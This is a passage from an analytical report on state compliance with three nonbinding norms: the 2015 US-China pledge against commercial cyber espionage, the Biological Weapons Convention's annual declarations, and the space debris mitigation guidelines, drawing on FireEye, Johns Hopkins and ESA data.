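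The condition about intent matters most because it left both governments free to spy for national security, even on private firms. In *A New Old Threat*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal and Laskai point out that the pledge might not protect defense contractors or makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, because a government could say it stole from them for security reasons. The word "knowingly" also lets a government deny that it knew what its contractors were doing. Xi also told Barack Obama that he could not guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion Chinese, according to Obama's remarks in *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

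The two governments set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, which would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. Nobody was responsible for checking whether either government was still stealing. Obama said the question now was whether actions would follow the words, and that he would keep sanctions available.

Obama said at the news conference that the United States did not hack for commercial gain. Documents leaked by the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 had shown American agencies spying on Brazil's state oil company, but Washington said it did not pass such information to American firms. China had also consistently denied commercial spying, according to The China Story, an Australian website on Chinese affairs, so on paper neither country had to change anything. But if the American accusations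 were right, the pledge required much more of China than the UN norms did, because China would have to give up something it was doing on a large scale.

China made a similar deal with Britain a month later. In November 2015 the G20, a group of large economies that includes all three great powers, also accepted the norm, according to *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (Segal 2016). The G20 version dropped the word "knowingly", which closed one loophole, but kept the condition about intent.

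### The pressure before the summit

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant reported that Unit 61398 of the Chinese army had stolen from companies for years. An American commission estimated the same year that intellectual property theft of all kinds, not only hacking, cost the United States more than $300 billion a year and that China was responsible for 50 to 80 percent of it. These estimates are very rough, but they made the issue hard for a president to ignore. Obama raised it with Xi in California in June 2013, just as Snowden's disclosures weakened the American position by drawing attention to the country's own hacking.

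In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies, the first U.S. charges against foreign officials for commercial hacking. That August it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on American military aircraft. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and firms that profit from such theft.

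Late that summer, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies and individuals under the order. On 16 September, nine days before the summit, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington, so China sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate. China accepted the pledge under a specific and credible threat of sanctions.

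### What FireEye counted

The best public data on what happened next come from FireEye, the security firm that had bought Mandiant. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that the firm suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The data come from FireEye's investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and the detection equipment installed for its customers.

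FireEye found 262 network compromises, meaning cases where hackers got into a victim's network remotely. Of these, 182 were at American organizations and 80 were in 25 other countries. According to Segal, FireEye's monthly count of active compromises fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

The summit did not cause most of the decline in hacking. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Hacking was already falling when it dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye's analysts thought China might have arranged that later drop to avoid embarrassment.

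Some of the hacking continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them got into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. Another group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal it, and one left a back door at an American healthcare organization. A group that had been attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States since mid-2014 kept using the same tools.

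These cases are weaker evidence of a breach than they look. FireEye listed ten episodes but did not report seeing a company's trade secrets leave the network in any of them. Several targets were also ambiguous. Navigation technology, for example, is useful to both an airline and a missile force, and FireEye said it could not classify such thefts without knowing who used the data.

The total of 262 compromises has a similar problem. It counts break-ins regardless of the hackers' purpose, so it includes spying that the pledge allowed, and it covers government bodies as well as companies. FireEye's view was also incomplete because it depended on where its customers were. The company doubted that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups to the same degree, because some may have been contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals.

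### Why the starting date matters

Break-ins were already falling before the September 2015 pledge, and the decline could have continued without it. Crediting the pledge therefore requires evidence that break-ins fell faster afterward than they would have otherwise, or that they stayed low when they would have risen. FireEye claimed neither, and concluded that the agreement was one point in a longer series of changes.

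A year later one of its own strategists was more positive. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, wrote that the 182 American cases declined steadily before the agreement, and that the theft of American intellectual property then dropped quickly to "near-zero levels". An internal FireEye study had also found a dramatic decrease in the hacking of Western companies involved in genetic research, a priority in China's five-year plan. If theft did fall faster than break-ins, the pledge may have had some effect on the conduct it covered. But the published study counted only break-ins, and comparing genetics cases before and after the pledge has the same weakness as the main comparison unless the earlier trend is known.

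Porter accepted that FireEye might have missed stealthier groups or theft from foreign subsidiaries. He thought this could not explain the whole decline, because over half of the Fortune 500 were FireEye customers and other large vendors were also watching. That is a good argument that something changed, though FireEye has an interest in being seen as a reliable monitor. It is a weaker argument against a partial shift to quieter methods, which would also lower the count.

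### The evidence from 2017 and 2018

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks.

Others were not convinced. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, said in April that there was "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly violated the agreement, and that China had exploited the leeway in the agreement's wording. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in July that "most people think" the deal was holding (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official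 under Obama, noted that the Trade Representative's only specific example from after 2015 was Boyusec, and asked whether the Chinese state had ordered that hacking or the firm merely had government ties. The State Department said only that it was monitoring China's conduct. Also in July, American intelligence agencies reported that Chinese theft continued but "at lower volumes" than before the deal, according to *Chinese theft continues in cyberspace as new threats emerge* (2018).

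Opinion shifted that autumn. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute worked with American and German researchers to examine whether China had kept its promise to the United States, Germany and Australia. The institute's summary, *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), reports that China was clearly or probably in breach with all three. Its evidence for Germany and Australia is thin. For Germany, it cites a survey in which 53 percent of companies said cyber espionage had affected them, which does not show who was responsible. One of its Australian examples predates Australia's agreement with China, and another is an attack on a university.

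The evidence for the United States was better. In November 2018, the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* gathered reports from several security firms. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer had described a "huge pickup in activity" over the previous year and a half, which puts the start in early 2017, and blamed the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. FireEye had seen dormant Chinese groups become active again and noted more theft of information about prices, contracts and planned acquisitions. The same office was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods over these practices, so it had a reason to present the strongest case against China.

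Some of that case concerned conduct the pledge did not cover. The Trade Representative emphasized an October 2018 indictment that accused two Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers of stealing from 13 companies, partly to get the design of a jet engine while a Chinese state-owned firm was trying to build its own. The pledge forbids exactly this kind of theft, but the indictment covers hacking from 2010 to May 2015, before the pledge existed. Another case the US government publicized that autumn, over memory-chip designs from the American firm Micron, mainly involved employees who took files when they left, which the cyber pledge did not cover.

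Officials no longer hedged, however. On 1 November Attorney General Jeff Sessions said that China had obviously not kept its commitment. A week later Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official and former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement".

The most convincing accusation came on 20 December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two members of APT10, a group they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The group had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach their clients, including ordinary commercial businesses. Prosecutors said the campaign had continued into 2018. The United States and Britain, which had both received China's promise in 2015, accused it of breaking that promise, and several other allies also condemned the hacking. China denied the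 accusations.

### Why the hacking fell and came back

The threat of sanctions explains why China signed. It also fits some of the timing, since hacking began to decline around the first indictments in May 2014. But hacking stayed low for at least nine months after the summit, when the threat had eased, so fear of imminent punishment cannot fully explain the decline.

Changes inside China fit the timing about as well. Segal, who wrote the American part of the Australian institute's study, describes army hackers who used official equipment after work to steal for private profit. Xi's anticorruption campaign caught up with them. The army was also centralizing its scattered hacking units, and in December 2015 it moved them into a new Strategic Support Force with orders to concentrate on military goals. Commercial espionage then passed to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more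 skilled. On this account, commercial hacking fell only while one agency took over from another, and Xi received diplomatic credit for something he was doing anyway. The recovery in 2017, with the ministry as the main suspect, fits this explanation. But the ministry was already hacking companies before the handover, since its officers in the jet-engine case had been doing so since 2010.

Better concealment could make the decline look larger than it was. The Trade Representative's update cites experts who saw Chinese hackers switching to generic tools that leave few traces. Attacks through service companies could have a similar effect, because one break-in gives access to many clients. In *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* (2018), Segal argues that the right measure is the harm to the American economy, not the number of attacks. The attacks in FireEye's graph might have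 declined while the losses did not. Nobody has published data on losses over time that could settle this.

The two governments may also have understood the exception for national security differently. China's national security law of July 2015 treats economic security as part of national security, and the state owns many of the country's most ambitious firms. An official who steals a chip design for such a firm could sincerely describe the theft as a security operation. But the pledge covers theft intended to help companies compete, even if it also serves national security. This explanation fits borderline cases, such as aerospace and semiconductors, better than the theft of pricing information and contracts.

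The trade war may well have removed a reason for China to restrain its hacking, but it did not start the resurgence if CrowdStrike was right that hacking picked up in early 2017. Segal and Laskai suggest that China may have seen little point in honoring the deal once Washington was restricting its investments and taxing its exports. The Trump administration opened its trade investigation in August 2017 and imposed the first of the resulting tariffs in July 2018.

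The explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. American pressure and Chinese military reform reduced the volume of hacking from 2014, the pledge gave China a reason to keep it low while relations were good, and a more capable agency resumed the hacking by 2017. If so, the pledge had a modest effect that lasted perhaps a year or two. The Chinese government was able to restrain its hackers before a summit, which suggests that it could have done more if it had wanted to.

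### Accusations since then

In July 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and other allies jointly criticized China over a mass attack on Microsoft's email software, and Washington accused the Ministry of State Security of using contract hackers who also stole for themselves. American officials have continued to accuse China of commercial hacking. In their March 2025 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies said China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America. That July, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accuse of stealing COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020 on the ministry's orders. This is another borderline case, because a government might want such research for public health as much as for its drug companies.

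Much of the official alarm in 2025 was about spying that the pledge never covered. In August the United States and a dozen allies jointly warned that Chinese hackers were in telephone networks around the world and could use that access to track people's movements and communications. But in July Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic intelligence service, said that foreign cyber spies had stolen almost A$2 billion worth of trade secrets and intellectual property from Australian companies in a single year. He named China, Russia and Iran among the countries that spy on Australia, but did not break the total down by country.

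## Do states file the biological weapons declarations they agreed to, and are the declarations true?

It is easier to check whether a government has filed its yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention than to settle the dispute over the 2015 espionage pledge, in which one side alleged secret hacking and the other denied it. About three in five members now file, and the great powers do so regularly. But the Soviet Union filed while it ran a vast secret weapons program, and the United States left secret projects out of its forms.

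### Why a binding treaty acquired nonbinding forms

When governments negotiated the Convention around 1970, the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. The United States had just given up its own germ weapons, which it thought had little military use, and did not insist on them. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

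In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The dispute exposed a weakness in the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided no way to determine the cause.

At their second review conference in 1986, one of a series held roughly every five years, the members agreed to exchange information annually "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The agreement did not require a treaty amendment, which every government would have had to ratify. Scientific experts designed the forms in 1987, and the first completed forms arrived that year.

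The 1986 text says that members "are to implement" the exchange, and diplomats called it politically binding. Later conferences have only urged or called on members to take part. In August 2025 delegates were still arguing about whether filing is an obligation, according to analyst Richard Guthrie's report from the Convention's meetings in Geneva, *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (CBW Events, 2025). Several wanted to settle the matter by making the returns mandatory. The dispute affects how compliance is judged, because if filing is voluntary, a state that has never filed has broken no commitment.

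### What the forms ask for

The first exchange covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. The third review conference added four more topics in 1991. The members dropped the form on contacts in 2011 and have not changed the rest since. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the UN office that serves the Convention, lists the current topics.

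| Form | What a government reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centers and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest containment |
| A, part 2 | Biodefense research programs |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of infectious disease or of illness caused by toxins |
| C | Publication of research results and use of the knowledge |
| E | Laws and regulations |
| F | Offensive and defensive biological programs since 1946 |
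| G | Vaccine factories |

Returns are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Governments can tick a box on the cover sheet to say they have nothing to declare, or nothing new. They may also send only some of the forms, which Japan encourages as a way for newcomers to start. A return with one form therefore counts as much as a complete one.

Nobody checks the declarations that states file. Daniel Feakes, who heads the UN office, told members in August 2025 that the declarations do not replace verification and were not designed to assess compliance, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has binding declarations and sends inspectors to the declared sites.

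### How many states file

Fewer than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members filed declarations in any year before 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), a study from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The number passed 100 for the first time in 2023, when 106 members filed, and reached 113 in 2024, or 60 percent of the members. By 12 September 2025, the UN office had received 108 declarations and expected to beat the 2024 record.

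Feakes reported that only 63 members, a third of the total, had filed every year from 2020 to 2025. Another 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020. Punctuality has also improved, but only 67 returns arrived by the April deadline in 2025.

The UN office deserves some of the credit for the increase. Since 2022 it has run 55 training events for people from 145 member states, and in 2024 it opened a simpler online portal. Training cannot explain the whole increase, because filings began rising after 2017. Still, the increase suggests that many governments had failed to file because they lacked the staff or the interest, rather than because they had something to hide. This is close to what Chayes and Chayes would predict.

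Counts differ between sources for several reasons. For 2023, CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns, while Shearer and colleagues give 104. Shearer and colleagues left out second copies from four countries, such as Canada's return in French as well as English. Including those copies would bring their total to 108, so late arrivals probably explain part of the difference. The years can also be confused because returns filed in 2024 describe 2023. The UN office once attached the figure of 113 to activities in 2024. The number of members also varies, with 189 in the UN's 2025 papers and 190 in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from SIPRI, the Swedish peace research institute.

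Most of the returns are not public. Every member can read all of them through a password-protected site, but each government decides whether outsiders can read its own. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 returns for 2023, of which 31 were open to everyone. In August 2025 the public share was 35 percent.

### The five permanent members

Past participation was poor, but not because of the strongest states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have filed regularly since the first exchange in 1987. China and France both joined the Convention in 1984. France files regularly, and the US State Department says China has filed every year since 1989, though China dates its first return to 1988. The UN's register, UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026), links to an overview table of filings since 1987.

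These states differ more in what they publish. The United States has published its declarations since 2010, and in 2023 it filed a public version and a restricted one. Britain also publishes its declarations. Russia and China have generally shared theirs only with other governments.

Judged by filing alone, the great powers have honored this norm better than most member states. This is a weak achievement because filing requires almost nothing new from a state with a large bureaucracy. Its ministries already hold most of the information, and it can repeat last year's answers. Compliance is much harder for a state with a secret program, since a truthful declaration would expose it.

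### Why others do not file, and who reads the returns

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews about problems with the declarations. They spoke with 53 people from 24 countries who prepare or use the declarations, including 38 who worked on or with national delegations and 15 independent experts. They tagged transcript passages by topic, counted how often each topic came up and summarized the main themes.

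The sample leans toward countries that file regularly, which gave 17 of the 23 interviews with delegations. The researchers had invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and 11 member states declined to take part. The named participants include Americans and Britons but no Russians or Chinese. The study is therefore a good guide to the practical difficulties of filing, but it reveals little about why some states prefer not to file.

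Interviewees said states fail to file mainly because they disagree over whether they have to and because the work seems to outweigh the benefit. An official has to find out which laboratories and programs count, often across several ministries and private firms, and the same few people may also handle reports under other agreements. The first declaration is by far the hardest, because later ones can start from the previous year's text. Feakes added that many national officials cannot legally demand the information from other parts of their own government.

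Low participation also discourages filing, because the effort is harder to justify when half the members don't file and people doubt the accuracy of the declarations from the rest. Some delegations still found filing useful at home, whether or not other countries read their declarations, because it showed them which laboratories their country had and where its laws had gaps.

Few people read the declarations. At the end of 2024 the UN office polled officials who handle the Convention in their own countries. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29 percent never looked at other countries' declarations, 30 percent hardly ever did, 34 percent sometimes did and 7 percent did so regularly. The respondents had traveled to Geneva for a workshop on the Convention, so readership among all such officials may be lower. Intelligence analysts in a few capitals probably read the declarations more closely, but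 the poll did not cover them. Shearer and colleagues found that no body under the Convention has the job of summarizing the declarations or following up contradictions.

Many interviewees also worried that the declarations contained wrong or missing information, and some suspected certain governments of leaving out forbidden work on purpose. Others pointed to innocent causes, such as different ideas of what counts as biodefense. The interviewees did not expect a government to report anything incriminating, and several thought it would share only what it wished to. The study did not test these views, but two cases from the history of the exchange do.

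### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union described laboratories and research in its declarations but did not mention weapons. It had enlarged its weapons program in the early 1970s, while it was signing and ratifying the Convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine industry. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people and covered diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced hundreds of tons of anthrax agent in a war.

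Western governments learned most of this from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four of the network's institutes, where their hosts denied any work on weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second in command, left for the United States in 1992. After the Soviet collapse Kazakhstan let American officials into the Stepnogorsk factory, and the two countries later dismantled it.

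This proves that the Soviet program existed and that the declarations were false. The nonbinding form of the exchange does not explain the lie, because the Soviet Union was also violating the binding treaty. It could not have declared its program truthfully without admitting that violation.

False returns can still have some use. If another government discovers a laboratory that a return should have listed, the omission is evidence that someone wanted to hide it. But that government needs its own sources of information, and before Pasechnik's defection the West had few good ones inside the program.

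### What Russia admitted

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, told American and British leaders in early 1992 that the program had existed, and he banned it by decree that April. In May he said in a newspaper interview that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson confirmed this independently, reporting in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

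The returns filed in 1992 were the first to include form F, on past programs. Russia used it to declare that the Soviet Union, and then Russia itself, had run an offensive program from 1946 to March 1992. Few governments have admitted to breaking an arms treaty for its entire existence, and Russia did so on a nonbinding form. The admission resulted from the defections, Western pressure and the fall of the Soviet government rather than from the form, but the form put it on an official record that other members could cite.

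American and British officials found Russia's declaration incomplete. Russia denied having any stockpiles and said too little about Biopreparat. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to visit each other's sites. Western teams visited civilian institutes in Russia, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain. The three governments never agreed on access to military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to describing the Soviet work as defensive. Three military institutes, at Sergiev Posad, Kirov and the former Sverdlovsk, have still not admitted foreign inspectors.

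### The American projects

On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs, without putting live agents in them. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed, and used it to grow harmless bacteria. In the third project, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically altered, to test the American vaccine against it.

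None of this appeared in the American returns. The Bush administration did not dispute that the projects existed and said that all of them were defensive and legal. But part 2 of form A covers biodefense programs, so defensive projects belonged there. A government could fairly defend a small omission by saying that the form calls for a summary of its program and not for every classified experiment, but that defense is hard to extend to a working germ factory.

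Whether the projects broke the treaty itself is still disputed. The Convention allows work with germs for protective purposes, but it bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes, with no exception for defensive tests. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether a replica bomblet was lawful.

The United States left out two small tests, Clear Vision and Bacchus, while the Soviet Union hid preparations to fight with germs. But both governments omitted the work that other members would most have wanted to know about. In July 2001, six weeks before the newspaper's report, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added binding declarations and visits to the Convention. The newspaper reported that the wish to keep such projects secret was a significant reason.

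### What the great powers allege now

The current accusations are much less certain. Since 2021, the State Department has said in its yearly compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program. Before that, it said only that Russia's declarations failed to show whether it had ended the Soviet program. The public versions of the reports don't include the evidence. In October 2024, *The Washington Post* published satellite images of large new buildings at Sergiev Posad, some with features of high-containment laboratories. The buildings are consistent with either a weapons program or the defensive research that Russia says it does there.

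The State Department also believes that China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says it cannot tell whether China has ended it. It notes that China has never mentioned such a program in its declarations. China denies ever having one. The claim remains an allegation because no defector, document or site comparable to the Soviet evidence has become public.

Russia accuses the United States in turn. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it claimed that the Pentagon had been running military biological laboratories there. The United States had funded Ukrainian laboratories for years, through a program first set up to secure Soviet weapons materials, and says the laboratories do public health work. Russia called a special meeting of the Convention's members that summer, which ended without agreement. In November it asked the Security Council to investigate. Only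 Russia and China voted in favor. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

China has supported Russia's demands and says the United States controls 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. The United States replies that the laboratories belong to the host countries, which receive American help. China also blames the United States for blocking verification since 2001, which is largely accurate for the 2001 protocol.

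Russia wants the declaration forms to also cover military biological work that a state does abroad and factories that make animal vaccines. Several people told Shearer and colleagues that the motive was political, and that such a form might cast suspicion on ordinary health aid to poorer countries. One interviewee wanted the information but feared that Russia would use it for disinformation. However, the American omissions of 2001 are a good argument for asking about military work in more detail.

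### The Working Group's last week

In 2022 the ninth review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group, open to all members, to strengthen the treaty. Its seven topics include transparency and verification. The conference urged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Russia has blocked agreement among members of the Biological Weapons Convention more than once. During 2024 many members wanted to hold a special conference the following year to set up two new bodies, one to advise on science and the other to organize help for poorer countries. That December, Russia put forward its own interpretation of the mandate of the treaty's working group and halted the plan, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). A year later the group again closed without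 a final report. The members' annual meeting, planned for three days, then ended after one because they could not agree on a program of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, CBW Events reported.

The group therefore added a session in February 2026. Delegates agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another group on compliance and verification, but not on what that group should discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States wanted to limit verification to the first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many others wanted verification to cover more, and some would include the promise of scientific cooperation.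 Delegates also disagreed on whether the text should list past proposals for changing the declarations, including Russia's.

At the start of the August session, delegations withheld formal approval from passages they had accepted in informal talks, which visibly frustrated the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia had been the main objectors in recent sessions, and their ministers had agreed a week earlier to cooperate more closely at such meetings. The United States also raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification, and it opposed letting donors that are not members, such as the European Union, pay into the planned aid fund. At the UN in 2025, it had invited other countries to join an American-led verification project that would use AI to monitor the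 Convention.

Negotiators did not settle the passage on the declarations until the last afternoon, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time. The August 2025 draft had proposed training, a step-by-step approach for newcomers, a better online portal and a review of possible changes to the forms. None of these measures would make filing compulsory or assign anyone to check the declarations.

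After the August session, the UN office calculated that delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, but no government has to stand by any part of it if the text as a whole fails. The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14–16 December is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), doubts that members would then pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to ask whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons but not their possession, would be a better place to continue the talks.

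## Who follows the space debris guidelines, and who does not?

The space debris guidelines are easier to check than the other norms because outsiders can track a dead satellite by radar and work out when it will fall, whereas they can rarely tell whether a biological weapons declaration is true. Most owners of geostationary satellites follow the guidelines. Most small satellites in low orbits also meet the 25-year rule, but usually because thin air drags them down without the operator's help. Large satellites comply much less often, and China accounts for most of the newly abandoned rocket stages that will stay in orbit for decades. China and Russia have also destroyed satellites in weapons tests that scattered fragments through busy orbits.

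### What the guidelines call for

Objects in low Earth orbit (below 2,000 kilometers) typically collide at more than 10 kilometers a second. At that speed a fragment 5 millimeters wide can end a satellite's mission, and a larger one can shatter the satellite into thousands of new fragments. In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler warned that such collisions could become a chain reaction.

How long debris lasts depends mostly on its height. A dead satellite at 400 kilometers usually falls within a year or two, because it still passes through the top of the atmosphere. One at 800 kilometers can stay up for centuries. Nothing falls from geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometers up, where satellites stay above the same place on Earth.

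The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe and Japan founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) in 1993, and China's agency joined later. The members agreed on their first debris guidelines in 2002 and have revised them several times, most recently in IADC (2025).

Under the guidelines, operators should design satellites and rockets to release as little debris as possible in normal use. They should avoid collisions and prevent explosions, mainly by venting leftover fuel and discharging batteries at the end of a mission (passivation). When a mission in low orbit ends, they should send the satellite or rocket stage straight into the atmosphere or leave it where it will fall within 25 years. In 2020 the agencies added a target success rate for these disposals, now at least 90 percent, and in 2025 they added a goal of 99 percent.

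Operators of geostationary satellites should instead push them up into a graveyard orbit that stays clear of the working zone for at least 100 years. The IADC's formula for the minimum climb in kilometers is 235 + 1,000 × C × A/m. The 235 combines the 200 kilometers above geostationary height that the agencies want to protect with the 35 kilometers that a satellite might lose to the uneven pull of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The second term allows for the pressure of sunlight, where C is how strongly the satellite responds to that pressure (usually 1.2 to 1.5), A is its area in square meters and m is its mass in kilograms without fuel. A satellite of 2,000 kilograms with an area of 60 square meters and a C of 1.3 should climb 235 + 39 = 274 kilometers.

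The agencies also agreed that nobody should deliberately destroy a satellite if the fragments would stay in orbit for long, and that a government that cannot avoid destroying one should do so at an altitude low enough for the fragments to fall soon.

In 2007 the UN's committee on outer space condensed the space agencies' guidelines into seven, which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* (2010) reproduces. They are "not legally binding", and states should carry them out "to the greatest extent feasible". They leave out the 25-year figure and state only that dead objects should not remain in low orbit for long. People who accuse a country of breaking the 25-year rule therefore mean the space agencies' version. The guideline on deliberate destruction makes an exception for "necessary" break-ups without defining the word.

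The guidelines required fairly little change from the states that wrote them. In 1988, Ronald Reagan ordered American agencies to limit debris, and Russia's space agency had its own debris standard by 2000. When the General Assembly endorsed the UN version in December 2007, it agreed that the guidelines reflected existing practices. But operators who would otherwise have abandoned their satellites had to make a real sacrifice to follow them, because disposal used fuel that could have kept a satellite working longer.

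### How outsiders measure compliance

The European Space Agency (ESA) publishes the most thorough yearly figures. Its latest report (ESA, 2026) combines orbit data from the American military's public catalog with a Russian catalog and the agency's own database of objects.

ESA first estimates when each satellite stopped working. If a satellite that used to adjust its orbit makes no adjustments for a full calendar year, ESA treats its mission as over. Many small satellites have no engines, so ESA assumes their missions last as long as those of similar satellites typically do. ESA then uses each object's past motion to estimate how strongly the air slows it, and calculates its path until it falls. An active Sun swells the atmosphere and brings debris down sooner, so for objects near the limits ESA repeats the calculation for different points in the 11-year solar cycle. For nearly circular orbits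 it uses the middle result.

This method does not depend on anyone's honesty. ESA deliberately avoids asking owners about their satellites, partly because some would not answer.

The method cannot cover every guideline, however. ESA does not measure passivation, because a satellite venting its fuel can look just like one making a small change of orbit. Its figures are also estimates that can change from one edition to the next. ESA deliberately leaves out who owns each object, so its data cannot show which countries comply.

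### Satellites that fall without help

A satellite can meet the 25-year rule even if its operator does nothing, as long as its orbit is low enough that it will fall in time. ESA calls this natural compliance. If the orbit is too high for that, the operator has to bring the satellite down at the end of the mission.

The table uses ESA data on satellites in low orbit that stopped working from 2020 to 2024. The figures are percentages by weight and exclude human spaceflight.

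| Satellite mass | Orbit already low enough, no action | Orbit already low enough, lowered anyway | Brought down from a higher orbit, or steered into the atmosphere | Meets 25-year limit | Meets 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99 | under 1 | 0 | 99 | 92 |
| 10 to 100 kg | 87 | under 1 | under 1 | 88 | 67 |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 40 | 51 | 1 | 92 | 88 |
| Over 1,000 kg | 37 | 4 | 15 | 57 | 40 |

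Small satellites comply with the 25-year rule at a very high rate, but their operators have seldom done anything at the end of the mission. Many of these satellites have no engines, so whether they comply depends on the orbit they were launched into.

In ESA's data on satellites of 100 to 1,000 kilograms, roughly one in ten of those that started in an orbit that was too high came down as the rule requires. The overall success rate can make compliance look much better. If one excludes the 40 percent of satellites that needed no action and took none, about 87 percent of the rest count as successful disposals, but nearly all of these were in orbits that already met the limit before their operators lowered them.

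The heaviest satellites are the most dangerous because they would create the most fragments in a collision. ESA finds that 57 percent of them meet the 25-year limit. In most of the other cases, the operator made no attempt to comply. Among the heaviest satellites that could not rely on atmospheric drag to bring them down in time, between an eighth and a quarter met the limit. The range depends on how one counts satellites that operators steered directly into the atmosphere, because some of these may already have been in low orbits.

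Natural compliance deserves some credit, because choosing a low orbit is one of the best ways to prevent debris and works even if the satellite breaks down. In 2018, for example, SpaceX asked American regulators to let it place some 1,600 of its Starlink internet satellites at 550 kilometers instead of 1,150, and mentioned debris among its reasons. But a lower orbit also makes the connection faster. As with the decline in Chinese hacking before the 2015 pledge, the conduct matches the norm but has other plausible causes.

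### How large constellations lift the average

Starlink is a constellation, a group of satellites that work together as one system. ESA counts a group as a constellation if it has at least 20 satellites from more than two launches spread over more than a year. ESA has identified 26 in low and medium orbits. Constellations are now so large that a few companies can change the worldwide compliance rate.

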